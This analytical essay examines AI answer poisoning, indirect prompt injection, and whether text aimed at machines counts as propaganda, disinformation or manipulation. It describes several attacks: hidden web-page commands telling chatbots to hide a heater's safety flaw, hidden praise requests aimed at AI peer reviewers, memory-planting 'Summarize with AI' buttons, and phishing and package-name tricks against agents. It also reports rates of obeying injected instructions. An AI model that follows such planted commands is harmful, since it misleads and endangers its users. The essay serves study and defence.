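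Optimization and poisoning can use the same techniques, so the difference has to lie in what the text says or how the publisher presents it. The articles about the Cactus Gravity Protocol used short paragraphs, questions with answers, statistics and quotations, which a marketing firm would also recommend for an honest page. Google now treats attempts to manipulate AI answers as spam, but Search Engine Journal notes that nobody outside the company knows how it distinguishes earned mentions from engineered ones.

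The most obvious criterion for poisoning is false content, and the hot-dog page meets it. Germain published one page under his own name on his own site, so he didn't fake independent support, but he knew the contest had never happened and wanted chatbots to say it had. That seems enough to call it poisoning, though a harmless case. His knowledge and intent matter because AI systems also repeat falsehoods that nobody planted. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026) describes how Perplexity reported a Google search update that never took place, citing two marketing agencies' blogs. The author thinks the claim originated in one AI-written article and other automated sites copied it. Readers are misled either way, but calling every such error poisoning would make the word useless for describing what a publisher did.

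Falsehood can't be the only criterion, however. Even if the Apollo-9 had been a real tracker that did everything its maker promised, the eight expert tests would still have come from one program, and no expert would have tested anything. A GEO vendor told CCTV that a client needs a complete "chain of evidence", so that the AI system finds the same advantages when it compares sources. The insider likewise advised writing from many angles to help with cross-checking. Both methods make one interested party look like several independent sources.

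Faked independence can mislead readers even when the claims are accurate. Caixin Global (2026), in an AI-generated digest of its own article, reports that listed companies in China meet GEO vendors before publishing their earnings. The vendors write up the client's preferred account and spread it across the sites that chatbots draw on. They promise that 80–90% of investors who ask a chatbot will see this version, a sales claim that nobody seems to have checked. Even if every figure in such an account is correct, an investor who takes it for the shared view of many commentators would be wrong about how much support it has.

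Concealment is the least reliable of the three criteria, because a poisoned text can mislead end readers even when it openly states that it is false. In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, uploaded two papers about an invented skin condition called bixonimania. One passage, quoted in Dagens' *Scientists invented fake disease*, read "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, chatbots were describing the condition as real, according to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*.

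Concealment alone doesn't make something poisoning either. The hotel doesn't say that it wrote its page with chatbots in mind, but its guests lose nothing by not knowing. Concealment matters when it hides who is speaking. If the owner of Sol Azteca had posted the planted sentence on Reddit, readers and AI systems would have taken it for a customer's opinion, which would again be faked independence, though with one false source instead of eight.

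So poisoning begins when a publisher plants a claim he knows is false or misrepresents who is behind it. Some common practices still count as optimization under this test, even though they can mislead. Germain mentions a study which found that when people asked ChatGPT for the best product of some kind, about 44% of its answers cited a post on a company's own blog that ranked the company first. Anyone who opens such a post can see whose it is. If the company honestly believes its ranking, it is the chatbot that misleads people, by repeating the ranking without saying that the top-ranked company wrote it, and only the chatbot's developer can correct that.

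The Pravda network belongs in the other category on both grounds. Many of its stories are false, although an operator who copies posts automatically may not know which ones. He also makes a few sources look like many by publishing copies of the same material under nearly a hundred site names, and this second ground applies regardless of what he knows about each story.

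## Instructions hidden in web pages

Germain could have added a sentence to his hot-dog page telling any AI system that read it to rank him first. That sentence would have been an injected instruction, a command from someone other than the user or the developer. Unlike a planted claim, which the system might accept or repeat, an injected instruction is meant to direct what the system does.

### One heater, two pages

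Suppose a company sells an electric heater that does not switch itself off when it falls over. A parent asks a chatbot which heater is safe for a child's bedroom, and the chatbot looks up the company's page. In one version of the page, the visible text falsely states that the heater switches itself off. In the other, the visible text is accurate, but the page also contains text that browsers don't display, with instructions for AI systems to recommend this heater and not to mention that it stays on after falling over.

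| | Page with a visible falsehood | Page with a concealed command |
|---|---|---|
| Machine reader (the chatbot) | Receives a statement about the heater, which it can compare with reviews and the manual | Receives an accurate description and a command. Checking facts doesn't help. The chatbot has to recognize that the company has no authority over its answer |
| End reader (the parent) | Reads that the heater switches itself off, and finds the same statement on opening the link | Reads a recommendation that leaves out the switch, and finds an accurate page on opening the link |
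| Inspector (a journalist or regulator, say) | Sees the false sentence at once, but needs the manual or a test to know that it is false | Sees nothing wrong in a browser, but can find the command in the page's code without knowing anything about heaters |

A command also depends less on a data void, because it can override a dozen accurate reviews if the chatbot follows it. In both cases, the chatbot still has to retrieve the page.

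Software can help check for hidden instructions. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, recommends that journals extract the text of a submitted file, read the text from an image of the same pages, and compare the two. A person would not have seen any words that appear only in the extracted text. This check finds any concealed text, including false claims, but it would miss a command printed in plain view.

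### Why a model can follow a stranger's command

When the parent asks about heaters, the chatbot's software joins the developer's instructions, the parent's question and the retrieved pages into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts how it continues. *Indirect Prompt Injection*, a paper by Akamai, which sells security services, describes this joining of trusted instructions with untrusted outside text as the core of the problem. Markers can show the model where each part begins, and developers train models to disregard commands in retrieved pages. But the model relies on training to make this distinction, and it can fail when the wording is unfamiliar. Conventional software can avoid the problem by handling outside text through a separate channel in which nothing runs as a command.

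The idea of exploiting this goes back to Greshake and colleagues (2023), who called it indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that once an application retrieves arbitrary text, an outsider can affect its users remotely, without access to their conversations. They demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, and on applications they had built. According to Lin, in March 2023 the researcher Arvind Narayanan used hidden text on a personal web page to make Microsoft's chatbot produce false information.

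Hidden text reaches the model because the programs that convert web pages into plain text usually ignore the styling that hides it. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested this with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. The three hidden by styling reached the model as ordinary text, as did one in a visible note. The conversion dropped the other two, which were elsewhere in the page's code. A person would have read that the service cost £52 a year, but the model also received an instruction to tell the user it was free.

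Developers can't simply train models to ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want an agent to follow one, such as a recipe or a set of installation notes. The line between claims and commands is therefore less clear than the heater example suggests. Many software companies publish files of installation notes for AI agents. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that researchers at Pandex checked 8,565 of these files and found 237 references to software packages that had moved, didn't exist or were otherwise wrong. Some of the abandoned names were available for anyone to claim, and the researchers published test programs that reported back when an agent ran them.

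When asked only to build a project with the company's software, two OpenAI models ran the researchers' program at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 30% of the time. The agents were doing what their users had asked but relied on wrong information in the company's own notes, and no one had injected an instruction. A model that never follows injected instructions could still make this mistake, so protection against them does little to stop an agent from acting on false claims.

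### Requests for praise in research papers

In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post work before publication. The instructions were meant for chatbots used by peer reviewers, the experts who advise a journal or conference on whether to accept a paper. Lin searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers, with the instructions in white or microscopic text. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked the system to recommend acceptance, and two asked for both. The other three outlined the whole review, including which strengths to emphasize and which trivial weaknesses to admit.

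The true number is probably higher, because the search could find only instructions left in the public version of a paper. An author could insert them for the reviewers and remove them before posting the paper. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from each other.

Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this because someone setting a trap could have asked for something that exposes the reviewer without helping the author, such as a review of a different paper. A few authors may have believed the excuse, but it doesn't explain why all 18 papers included requests for praise.

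Lin cites an experiment in which hidden instructions raised AI review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But at least one instruction from the real papers seems to have been much less effective. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a paper with an instruction to be positive and not mention any weaknesses. The model mentioned weaknesses anyway. It rated the paper very highly, but it did so without the instruction too. Lin also found that hidden instructions made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

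An author can get a better AI review without hiding text in the paper. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. A search for hidden text would not have flagged the rewritten papers, because they contained no injected instructions.

### Buttons that change an assistant's memory

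Companies have also used hidden instructions to promote themselves. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's own AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request was for a summary of the page, but it also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. If the instruction worked, the assistant stored it in its memory, a list of facts and preferences that many assistants carry over from one conversation to the next.

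Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Some prompts tried to store whole passages of advertising copy. All came from real businesses rather than criminals. Free software made it easy to add a button with such a prompt to a website.

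This technique gets around the distinction between user requests and retrieved text. The company's words appear where the user normally types, so even a model that ignored every command in a web page would have reason to treat them as the user's own. Once stored, they look like one of the user's preferences. The assistant may make a recommendation based on them weeks later, in a conversation about something else, with no link to the page where the user clicked. The user can find and delete the entry in the assistant's settings, but only if they think to look there.

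Microsoft counted attempts and gave no success rate. It reported that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior reported earlier. Its examples of serious harm, such as a business owner who loses the firm's reserves on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. The report shows that ordinary companies were willing to try this. Its count is probably low for the web as a whole because it covers only links that appeared in emails.

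The security expert Bruce Schneier compared the practice to search engine optimization and predicted that it would become "big business" (Schneier (2026), in *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*). The motive is the same, but search optimization changes the results that many people see, whereas each click on one of these buttons affects only one person's assistant. The manipulation is therefore harder for outsiders to detect, because an auditor who asks the same question from a fresh account will get an unaffected answer.

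Criminals use injected instructions too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, from Infosecurity Magazine, describes an email with a password-protected attachment to lure the recipient and hidden text aimed at the AI assistant summarizing the inbox. The hidden text could make the assistant describe the email as urgent, so that a recipient who had overlooked it would go back and open it. Propagandists want something similar from chatbots, since readers trust a message more when the assistant endorses it.

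IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* describes a scan of more than 217 million web server responses. It found nearly 8,000 sites with notes to AI systems in technical fields that browsers don't display. Only some of the notes tried to steer the system, and one of those demanded the answer "meow", apparently as a joke. Counting every hidden note as an attack would therefore exaggerate the number of attacks.

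### How often models obey

The most detailed recent measurements are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September. Its tests covered several kinds of agent work, and most compared the model with and without software that looks for injected instructions.

| Test | Conditions | Success rate without the extra software | Success rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, selected from public competitions | 0.1% on one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | Not given |
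| Browsing | 110 scenarios, ten attempts each, with attacks developed against an older Claude model | 2.64% of attempts | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each, by a program that refines its attacks | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% |
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each, by a stronger program trained on those same scenarios | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% |

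On the Gray Swan benchmark, 9.2% of attackers succeeded within 15 attempts against the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% succeeded against most of the others. The attacks had already worked against several models, so they were harder to resist than a typical hidden sentence on a web page. Even a low success rate can matter when many AI agents read the same page. If a hidden instruction worked 0.1% of the time, it would succeed about 1,000 times on a page read by a million agents.

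The coding result looks much worse than the others, but the attacking program had practiced on the test scenarios, an advantage real attackers seldom have. A filter that watches for cyberattacks also sent about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and attacks succeeded only against that model. Fable 5.1 resisted every attack in the 2,826 requests it answered, though these may have been easier to resist because the filter doesn't select requests at random. A user who has chosen a resistant model can therefore still get an answer from a less resistant one.

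Resistance to injected instructions has improved a great deal. In an earlier Gray Swan test, attacks broke through Claude Opus 4.5's defenses within ten attempts 33.6% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figure for Fable 5.1 is 0.7%. The two tests used different attacks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. For example, The Decoder gave Claude Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts as 2.0% when the model came out, but Anthropic's September document gives 4.8%, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and the testers had started to include answers from the older fallback models.

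Cheaper models may offer less protection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, the budget model, was less resistant on a Gray Swan benchmark than larger Claude models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when the attack came directly through chat and higher ones when it came through tools and outside content, which is how a web page would deliver it.

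These rates may be a poor guide to how often hidden instructions sway a recommendation. The Gray Swan scenarios test whether an agent takes a harmful action, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making a payment. The heater company wants only a favorable recommendation. That command could be harder for a model to recognize as hostile, because the parent did ask for a recommendation. One of Anthropic's safeguards also blocks dangerous actions, which don't include praising a heater.

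## Whether text aimed at machines is propaganda or disinformation

Governments have long published false news of victories, and most people would readily call that propaganda. The Velnitsa page is harder to classify because its publisher wrote it for crawlers and chatbots and expects almost no human visitors. Whether it is propaganda, disinformation, both or neither depends partly on what each word implies about the audience.

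### What the definitions require of an audience

*What Is Propaganda, and How Does It Differ From Persuasion?*, the first chapter of Jowett and O'Donnell's textbook, defines propaganda as a deliberate, systematic attempt to "shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" in a way that serves the propagandist. An attempt can fail and still be propaganda, and the message can be entirely true. The definition doesn't mention people, but the explanation does. Jowett and O'Donnell write that a person's perception of a message depends on their values, social roles, group norms and self-image, so a propagandist has to learn a great deal about the intended audience.

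The philosopher Sheryl Tuttle Ross defines propaganda as aimed at people. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* quotes her 2002 account, in which propaganda is a defective message that a political organization or movement, or someone acting for it, uses to win over "a socially significant group of people". Ross calls a message defective if it is false, inappropriate or misleadingly connected to other beliefs. The paper defends her account by adding two conditions: the message must serve direct political ends, and its producer must know about the defect or be at fault for not knowing. Under the second condition, a fanatic who sincerely believes his own poster can still be producing propaganda, but a politician who carefully repeats a scientific consensus that later turns out to be wrong is not.

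In *Precis of How Propaganda Works*, Stanley (2016) sorts propaganda by how it uses political ideals. Supporting propaganda advances an ideal by invoking it to stir up unreasoned emotion, such as groundless fear or pride. Undermining propaganda invokes an ideal to promote a goal that works against it. One of his examples is the American Southerners who appealed to freedom when they seceded to defend a society built on slavery. A page that called the occupation of Velnitsa a liberation would fit the same pattern.

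*The Defectiveness of Propaganda* points out that Stanley doesn't specify who the audience has to be. A text could therefore be undermining propaganda whoever or whatever reads it. But Stanley explains why propaganda works by appealing to emotions and to flawed ideologies, which keep the people who hold them from noticing the contradiction. His theory gives no reason to expect an effect on a reader without emotions or loyalties.

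*What Is Disinformation?* (Fallis, 2015) defines disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading someone, where "misleading" means likely to create false beliefs. Information can have this function because its source designed it to mislead, or because the source regularly benefits when it does. The second condition covers websites that attract readers with conspiracy theories their writers sincerely believe. Because different things mislead different people, a text can be disinformation for one reader and not for another.

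Another philosopher, Mona Simion, requires neither an intention nor a function. She defines disinformation as content that tends, in normal conditions, to create or increase ignorance in its audience. Take a true statement *p*, such as "the government controls Velnitsa", and a message *r*. On her account, *r* is disinformation about *p* for a given audience if

P(*p* | *r*) < P(*p*),

where P is the probability of *p* on the evidence that the audience is in a position to know. If a journalist's evidence makes it 90% likely that the government holds the town, and the false report lowers this to 40%, the report is disinformation for that journalist. It makes no difference whether the publisher lied, made a mistake, or ran software that produced the report without anyone wanting it to. The price of this breadth is that calling something disinformation no longer says anything about blame, a consequence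 Simion accepts. Her account still needs an audience, and one that has knowledge to lose.

### The argument from the audience

Someone who objects to calling the Velnitsa page propaganda could argue as follows:

1. Propaganda is addressed to people.
2. This page is addressed to software.
3. So this page is not propaganda.

Ross's definition directly supports the first premise. Jowett and O'Donnell's account and Stanley's account support it indirectly, through their claims about perceptions, emotions and loyalties. The second premise concerns the publisher's aims. It is true by assumption for Velnitsa, but the evidence leaves it uncertain for the Pravda network.

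This argument fails because "addressed to" has two meanings. If it means whoever or whatever receives the text first, the second premise is true but the first is false, since propaganda often goes to a printer, a broadcaster or an editor before it reaches the public. If it means those whose opinions the publisher wants to change, the first premise is plausible but the second is false, since the Velnitsa publisher wants to convince the chatbot's users, not the chatbot, that the town has fallen. Both premises are plausible only if "addressed to" means something different in each, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

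The argument that text aimed at machines isn't propaganda is weaker still for the Pravda network, because its articles are mostly copies of Telegram posts and news stories written for human readers. A post that was propaganda on Telegram is still propaganda after a program copies it to a site that crawlers visit. The argument is stronger for text written for machines from the start, such as the Wikipedia clones in the Social Design Agency's plans.

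A better version of the objection is about how such text works rather than where it goes. Suppose a party activist secretly alters a library's catalog so that every search for "taxes" leads to the party's pamphlets. The pamphlets are propaganda, but it would be odd to call the catalog cards propaganda, since they persuade nobody. Someone who writes pages to get past duplicate filters and rank well in searches arguably does something similar. The publisher influences which answer a person gets, but the chatbot writes the text that persuades them.

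This seems right about only some texts. A hidden command to recommend a heater is like the altered card, because it works only on the machine and the parent receives a different message from the one on the page. The claim that Velnitsa fell on Tuesday is more like a pamphlet, because the publisher wants people to believe it and its content reaches them intact even if the wording changes. A political campaign can use both. Jowett and O'Donnell define propaganda as an attempt rather than a text, so a hidden command could be part of a propaganda campaign without being a propaganda message.

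### The model as a carrier

The usual reply to the objection is that the AI system only carries the message to people. Jowett and O'Donnell describe two ways propagandists hide behind someone else, and both resemble what publishers now do with chatbots.

One way to disguise the origin of propaganda is to set up a source that appears independent, such as a newspaper that a foreign government secretly owns. In the Second World War, the New British Broadcasting Station claimed to be the work of discontented Britons but was a German operation. Another way is to plant a message in an outlet that people already trust, then quote the outlet. Before the United States entered the war, British intelligence wanted its material on WRUL, a New York radio station with a rule against broadcasting anything that hadn't already appeared in the American press. So British agents placed the material in friendly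 newspapers and had the station quote it.

A chatbot that retrieves a page from one of the Pravda sites is more like an editor who receives a planted wire story than like a front newspaper. The editor can cut the story, reword it, express doubt about it or throw it away, whereas a front newspaper's staff work for the propagandist, who can decide every word they print. The Pravda sites themselves are closer to front newspapers, since they look like local news outlets for dozens of countries. The WRUL operation also has a close parallel in search, where a publisher does better by placing a story on a site that AI tools already cite than on a new blog.

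Propagandists can also cite stories they planted as if they were independent evidence. A Soviet intelligence officer who defected in 1959 described how his office in Rangoon had articles from Moscow translated and placed in local publications under the names of Burmese writers. Soviet broadcasts then quoted the articles as "Burmese opinion". A publisher could similarly influence a chatbot's answer and then quote it as the judgment of a neutral machine.

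The carrier reply doesn't depend on having a person in the middle. The planted story has to convince the editor, whereas nobody reads the Velnitsa page before the chatbot uses it. But suppose a newspaper automates its night desk, so that software chooses the wire stories and lays out the page. A planted story would still reach the same readers with the same effect, and it would be strange if replacing the editor with software stopped it from being propaganda.

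The reply that a model is only a carrier for messages to people covers only attempts to reach those people. Graf and colleagues, who compared planted comments to propaganda whose "readers" are crawlers, distinguish two aims. An attacker might use a future model to reach its users, or might try to damage the model itself, for instance so that it produces nonsense when asked about a certain topic. An attacker with the second aim may have a political motive but, like someone jamming a radio station, sends the users no message.

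### What the publisher cannot foresee

Unlike the owner of a front newspaper, who knows what it will print, someone who publishes for chatbots doesn't know whether a chatbot will use the page, what the answer will be, or whether it will support or contradict the page. Mistral Large, for example, gave eight different answers about the village of Volnoye, and in the Manchester and Bern audit, most of the answers that linked to Pravda pages didn't support the false claim. This unpredictability is the most serious problem for the carrier reply, because speakers are normally responsible for a message only if it is in some sense their own.

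Propagandists have never had full control, however. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union spread a story that the United States had developed the AIDS virus as a weapon. The story appeared in more than 60 countries, in many variations, and when CBS reported it in 1987, the presenter said that the Soviet article offered no hard evidence. The campaign's organizers can't have known which outlets would use the story or how, but they knew what they wanted people to believe and expected enough outlets to repeat it. An attempt requires only a general intention of this kind.

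Foreseeing that a text will mislead someone isn't enough to make it disinformation. The editors of *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, know that a few readers will take its stories seriously, but Fallis doesn't count the stories as disinformation, because the editors neither intend this nor benefit from it. By the same reasoning, a publisher who does want people misled is spreading disinformation even if he can't predict who will be misled or what wording they will read.

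Fallis also explains how an answer can be disinformation even when the chatbot's developer has done nothing deceptive. A press secretary may innocently pass on a falsehood for her boss, and the falsehood is still disinformation because the boss intends people to believe it. A chatbot that repeats the Velnitsa report is similar, except that it works for the user rather than the publisher. If the chatbot debunks the report instead, its answer is not disinformation, though the page carrying the report still is.

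The reply fails when the model says something the publisher didn't plant. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, the model often repeated the story about arrests for arson with a number that wasn't in the planted text. Whoever spread the original posts is responsible for the story, but the new numbers are the model's own errors. Similarly, a model that reads a false report about Velnitsa might claim that the next town has fallen too. The publisher might welcome this claim, but that alone doesn't make it his message. The case would be less clear if he noticed that such errors regularly benefited him and kept publishing in order to cause them.

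The Velnitsa page is therefore propaganda in the ordinary sense if its publisher wants to influence what people think about the war. Uncertainty about the chatbot's answer affects how likely he is to succeed and how much of the result we can attribute to him, but it doesn't change what he is attempting.

### A flood of accurate articles

The example so far has been both false and political, so the difference between "propaganda" and "disinformation" has been easy to miss. Now suppose that a government at war publishes 100,000 accurate articles about the battles its army has won, none of which mentions the battles it lost.

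*The Defectiveness of Propaganda* discusses a small version of this case, in which a national news service reports a battle with light losses and leaves out another with heavy ones. The report is true but misleading, because the audience assumes that the news includes whatever matters most. That is enough to make it propaganda on Ross's definition. It can also be disinformation, since Fallis explicitly includes true statements used to mislead, such as the spin of politicians who emphasize only certain facts.

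Machine readers complicate this, because the misleading impression depends on people expecting a news service to report a major defeat. A program that collects training data has no such expectation and takes in 100,000 articles about victories. But someone who later asks a chatbot how the war is going may assume that the answer is complete. A reader who opened one of the articles could see that a government at war had published it, but the chatbot's answer may leave that out. So articles that would mislead few people directly could mislead many through a chatbot, and a publisher who relies on this is using them as disinformation even though each is accurate.

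Text can be propaganda without leaving a false impression, and it can be disinformation without having anything to do with politics. The table applies the definitions to four cases, assuming that the publisher wants to reach people through a chatbot.

| Text | Propaganda for Jowett and O'Donnell? | Propaganda for Ross, with the two added conditions? | Disinformation for Fallis? |
|---|---|---|---|
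| False report that Velnitsa has fallen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accurate articles about victories, with the defeats left out | Yes | Yes, because of what they omit | Yes, if they are likely to mislead and serve that purpose |
| Accurate articles praising a government's hospitals, which leave no false impression | Yes | No, because the message has no defect | No |
| Invented expert tests of the Apollo-9 fitness tracker, published to sell it | Yes, because they count advertising campaigns as propaganda | No, because the aim isn't political | Yes |

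Simion's definition gives the same results as Fallis's in these four cases. The hospital articles are what Jowett and O'Donnell call white propaganda, which is mostly accurate and comes from a correctly identified source. Their example is John Ford's film *The Battle of Midway*, which encouraged American patriotism without falsehood or deceit. Disinformation usually falls under black propaganda, which spreads falsehoods and hides or fakes its source.

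Much of what political organizations now make with AI is accurate or openly artificial. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, found many uses of AI that deceived nobody but still aimed to shape how people saw politicians and events. It argues that concern about deepfakes had led fact-checkers to focus on deception. Efforts to detect web flooding could develop the same focus. Someone who checked each of the 100,000 accounts of victories against a database of false claims would find nothing wrong, because the problem is what the whole collection leaves out.

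Definitions of propaganda differ mainly on whether it has to be defective. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* argues that dropping this requirement blurs the line between propaganda and ordinary political communication. That is a good reason to prefer Ross's definition, which keeps it, when the word is meant as an accusation. Jowett and O'Donnell's definition is more convenient for describing who publishes what and why, because an analyst can apply it without first deciding whether every article is misleading.

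### When only machines read it

If a relief organization's agent reads the false report and cancels the truck to Velnitsa, people go without supplies. But nobody has persuaded them of anything, and they may never hear of the report. The same is true when a shopping agent buys the Apollo-9 because of planted reviews and the agent's owner pays without having read anything about it. These people are end readers only in the sense that the result affects them. Ross's definition excludes both cases because the publisher hasn't tried to persuade a group of people.

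"Disinformation" fits more easily than "propaganda". Fallis discusses animals that give alarm calls when no predator is nearby, which makes others run away and leave food behind. Birds and squirrels presumably can't intend to deceive, but Fallis treats the false calls as disinformation because the caller regularly gets the food. He allows that an alarm call may not represent anything, in which case it wouldn't be information. That doubt doesn't apply to a web page stating that the town has fallen. If a false call can mislead a squirrel, a false report can presumably mislead a delivery agent, unless being misled requires a kind of belief that squirrels have and agents lack.

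The purest case of text aimed at machines would be agents that write only to one another. Moltbook, a Reddit-style site where AI agents post, comment and vote, comes closest, though people register the agents and give them their initial prompts. The site opened in January 2026, and Meta acquired it in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, examined 673,127 posts by 93,713 agents and 879,606 comments. They adapted Jowett and O'Donnell's definition of propaganda and had the language model GPT-4o-mini label whether each post was political and whether it was propaganda. Two experts checked a sample of 800 posts. On the propaganda label, the model agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.64 and 0.67 against 0.66, on a scale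 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The model labeled 6.3% of the posts as propaganda and 1% as political propaganda, which made up 42% of all political posts. Only 1,402 agents had written any political propaganda, and 50 of them produced nearly half of it. Of the 347 agents that posted political propaganda several times in a single community, 71 mostly restated the same narrative.

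Other agents did little to spread the political propaganda. Among the comments under political propaganda posts, 69% were neither political nor propaganda, and 6.6% were themselves political propaganda. Under ordinary posts, that share was 2.1%, but posts about politics naturally attract comments about politics.

These figures measure how many posts read like propaganda, which isn't quite the same as how much propaganda there was. Jowett and O'Donnell's definition requires a deliberate and systematic attempt, which can't be detected by classifying posts one at a time. The agent may be following its owner's instructions, in which case the owner could be a propagandist, or it may be imitating the political arguments in its training data with no aim. Ross's definition would exclude most of the labeled posts, because five out of six weren't political.

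Jose and colleagues also warn that some accounts may be run by people imitating agents, and that one person may control several accounts. People can read Moltbook too, so even there a propagandist may be writing for human visitors.

If no people were involved, propaganda could work only if the agents had something like attitudes, and the evidence that they have attitudes others can change is weak. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents on Moltbook mostly ignored feedback and didn't adapt to the agents they interacted with. What an agent wrote seemed to depend on its underlying model or initial prompt, and no agent had a lasting influence over the others.

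*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as more social, based on the activity of 148,000 of them in the site's first month. Agents posted more after one of their posts received many upvotes. When posts for creating a digital token flooded the site, agents in other communities objected, and about a third of the 886 posts discussing the flood were complaints. Hostility early in a thread also made later hostility more likely.

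The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues measured what agents wrote rather than how much, and an agent can post more often after a success without changing its views. Feng and colleagues found that agents strayed further from their declared personas after their most popular post, but agents also drifted from their personas over their first week in general, so the upvotes may not have caused the change. Complaints about spam are common in the human forums that models learn from, so an agent could complain about spam without having adopted a norm from other agents.

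It is also doubtful that the agents form a group. Nearly two-thirds of the posts in Feng and colleagues' data received no comments, and more than half were machine-formatted posts about the token. Some philosophers think that propaganda must create or destroy a group's ability to act together. This condition doesn't mention people, so posts aimed at agents could in principle meet it, for example by persuading thousands of shopping agents to boycott a company. The Moltbook studies report broadcasting and some imitation, but nothing so organized.

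A boycott by the agents would also have a political effect, but only because it would matter to people. This makes it difficult to call machine-only text propaganda, because the case isn't really machine-only if the agents' actions affect people, and it is hard to see what would make the text political if they don't.

The best answer to the dilemma is that affecting people isn't the same as persuading them. According to Jowett and O'Donnell, American forces dropped 29 million leaflets on Iraqi troops in the 1991 Gulf War, and three-quarters of the defectors said the leaflets and radio broadcasts had influenced them. The soldiers were the audience, even though their desertion also affected others. On this view, if AI agents managing an army's supplies read that the war was lost and stopped delivering ammunition, the agents would also be the audience.

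Whether the comparison holds depends on why the agents stopped. The leaflets appealed to soldiers' fears and hopes. A false report that convinces a supply agent that a depot has closed is more like a forged order. Such a report is disinformation if agents can be misled at all, but calling it propaganda adds little. The term "propaganda" would be more useful if agents had lasting preferences between governments or causes, if other agents' posts could change those preferences, and if agents then acted on them together. The Moltbook studies show little sign of this so far, though they cover only the site's first weeks.

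## Whether a machine can be manipulated or deceived

A false report that a depot has closed can mislead a supply agent only if AI agents can be misled at all. Security researchers usually write as if they can. In *AI Agent Traps* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues warn of web content "designed to manipulate, deceive, or exploit visiting agents". Philosophers mostly defined manipulation and deception with people in mind, and some of their definitions require the target to have properties that a language model may lack.

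### What the target must have

Deception requires the least of its target. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. An attempt that convinces nobody therefore isn't deception. The target only has to be capable of beliefs, and Mahon mentions chimpanzees, dogs and infants as possible targets. The deceiver doesn't have to address the target, since people can deceive someone who is listening in on their conversation.

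Lying has a stricter definition, which requires the liar to make a statement to someone he believes is a person who can understand it. By this definition, a person cannot lie to something he believes is a robot, but he can lie to people through a machine, for example by typing false answers into an ATM.

Manipulation has no agreed definition. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the same encyclopedia, sorts most accounts into three groups. One group treats manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Taken strictly, this leaves out most everyday manipulation, since someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defends a related view, that manipulation is hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits weaknesses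 in another person's decision-making, in a way the person isn't conscious of and couldn't easily discover. On this view, a guilt trip that the target sees through is only a failed attempt at manipulation, because the target can take it into account like any other influence.

Their definition excludes machines because it refers to persons. Dropping that word wouldn't help much, because the definition also depends on what the target is conscious of. If a model isn't conscious of anything, every influence on it is hidden, even an accurate news report, so hiddenness can't distinguish manipulation from honest information.

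The second group treats manipulation as trickery. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, tricks Othello into false beliefs, groundless suspicion and jealousy. Noggle's own early version defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them, such as truth for beliefs. The philosopher Claudia Mills describes it as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. To be tricked, a target must have beliefs or similar states that can be correct or faulty, and it must act on what it takes to be reasons.

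Accounts in the third group treat manipulation as pressure short of coercion, as when a patient takes a drug because the doctor would be upset otherwise. To be manipulated in this sense, a target must have a will of its own and something it would mind losing. These accounts matter less for planted web pages, which mostly contain false information or instructions.

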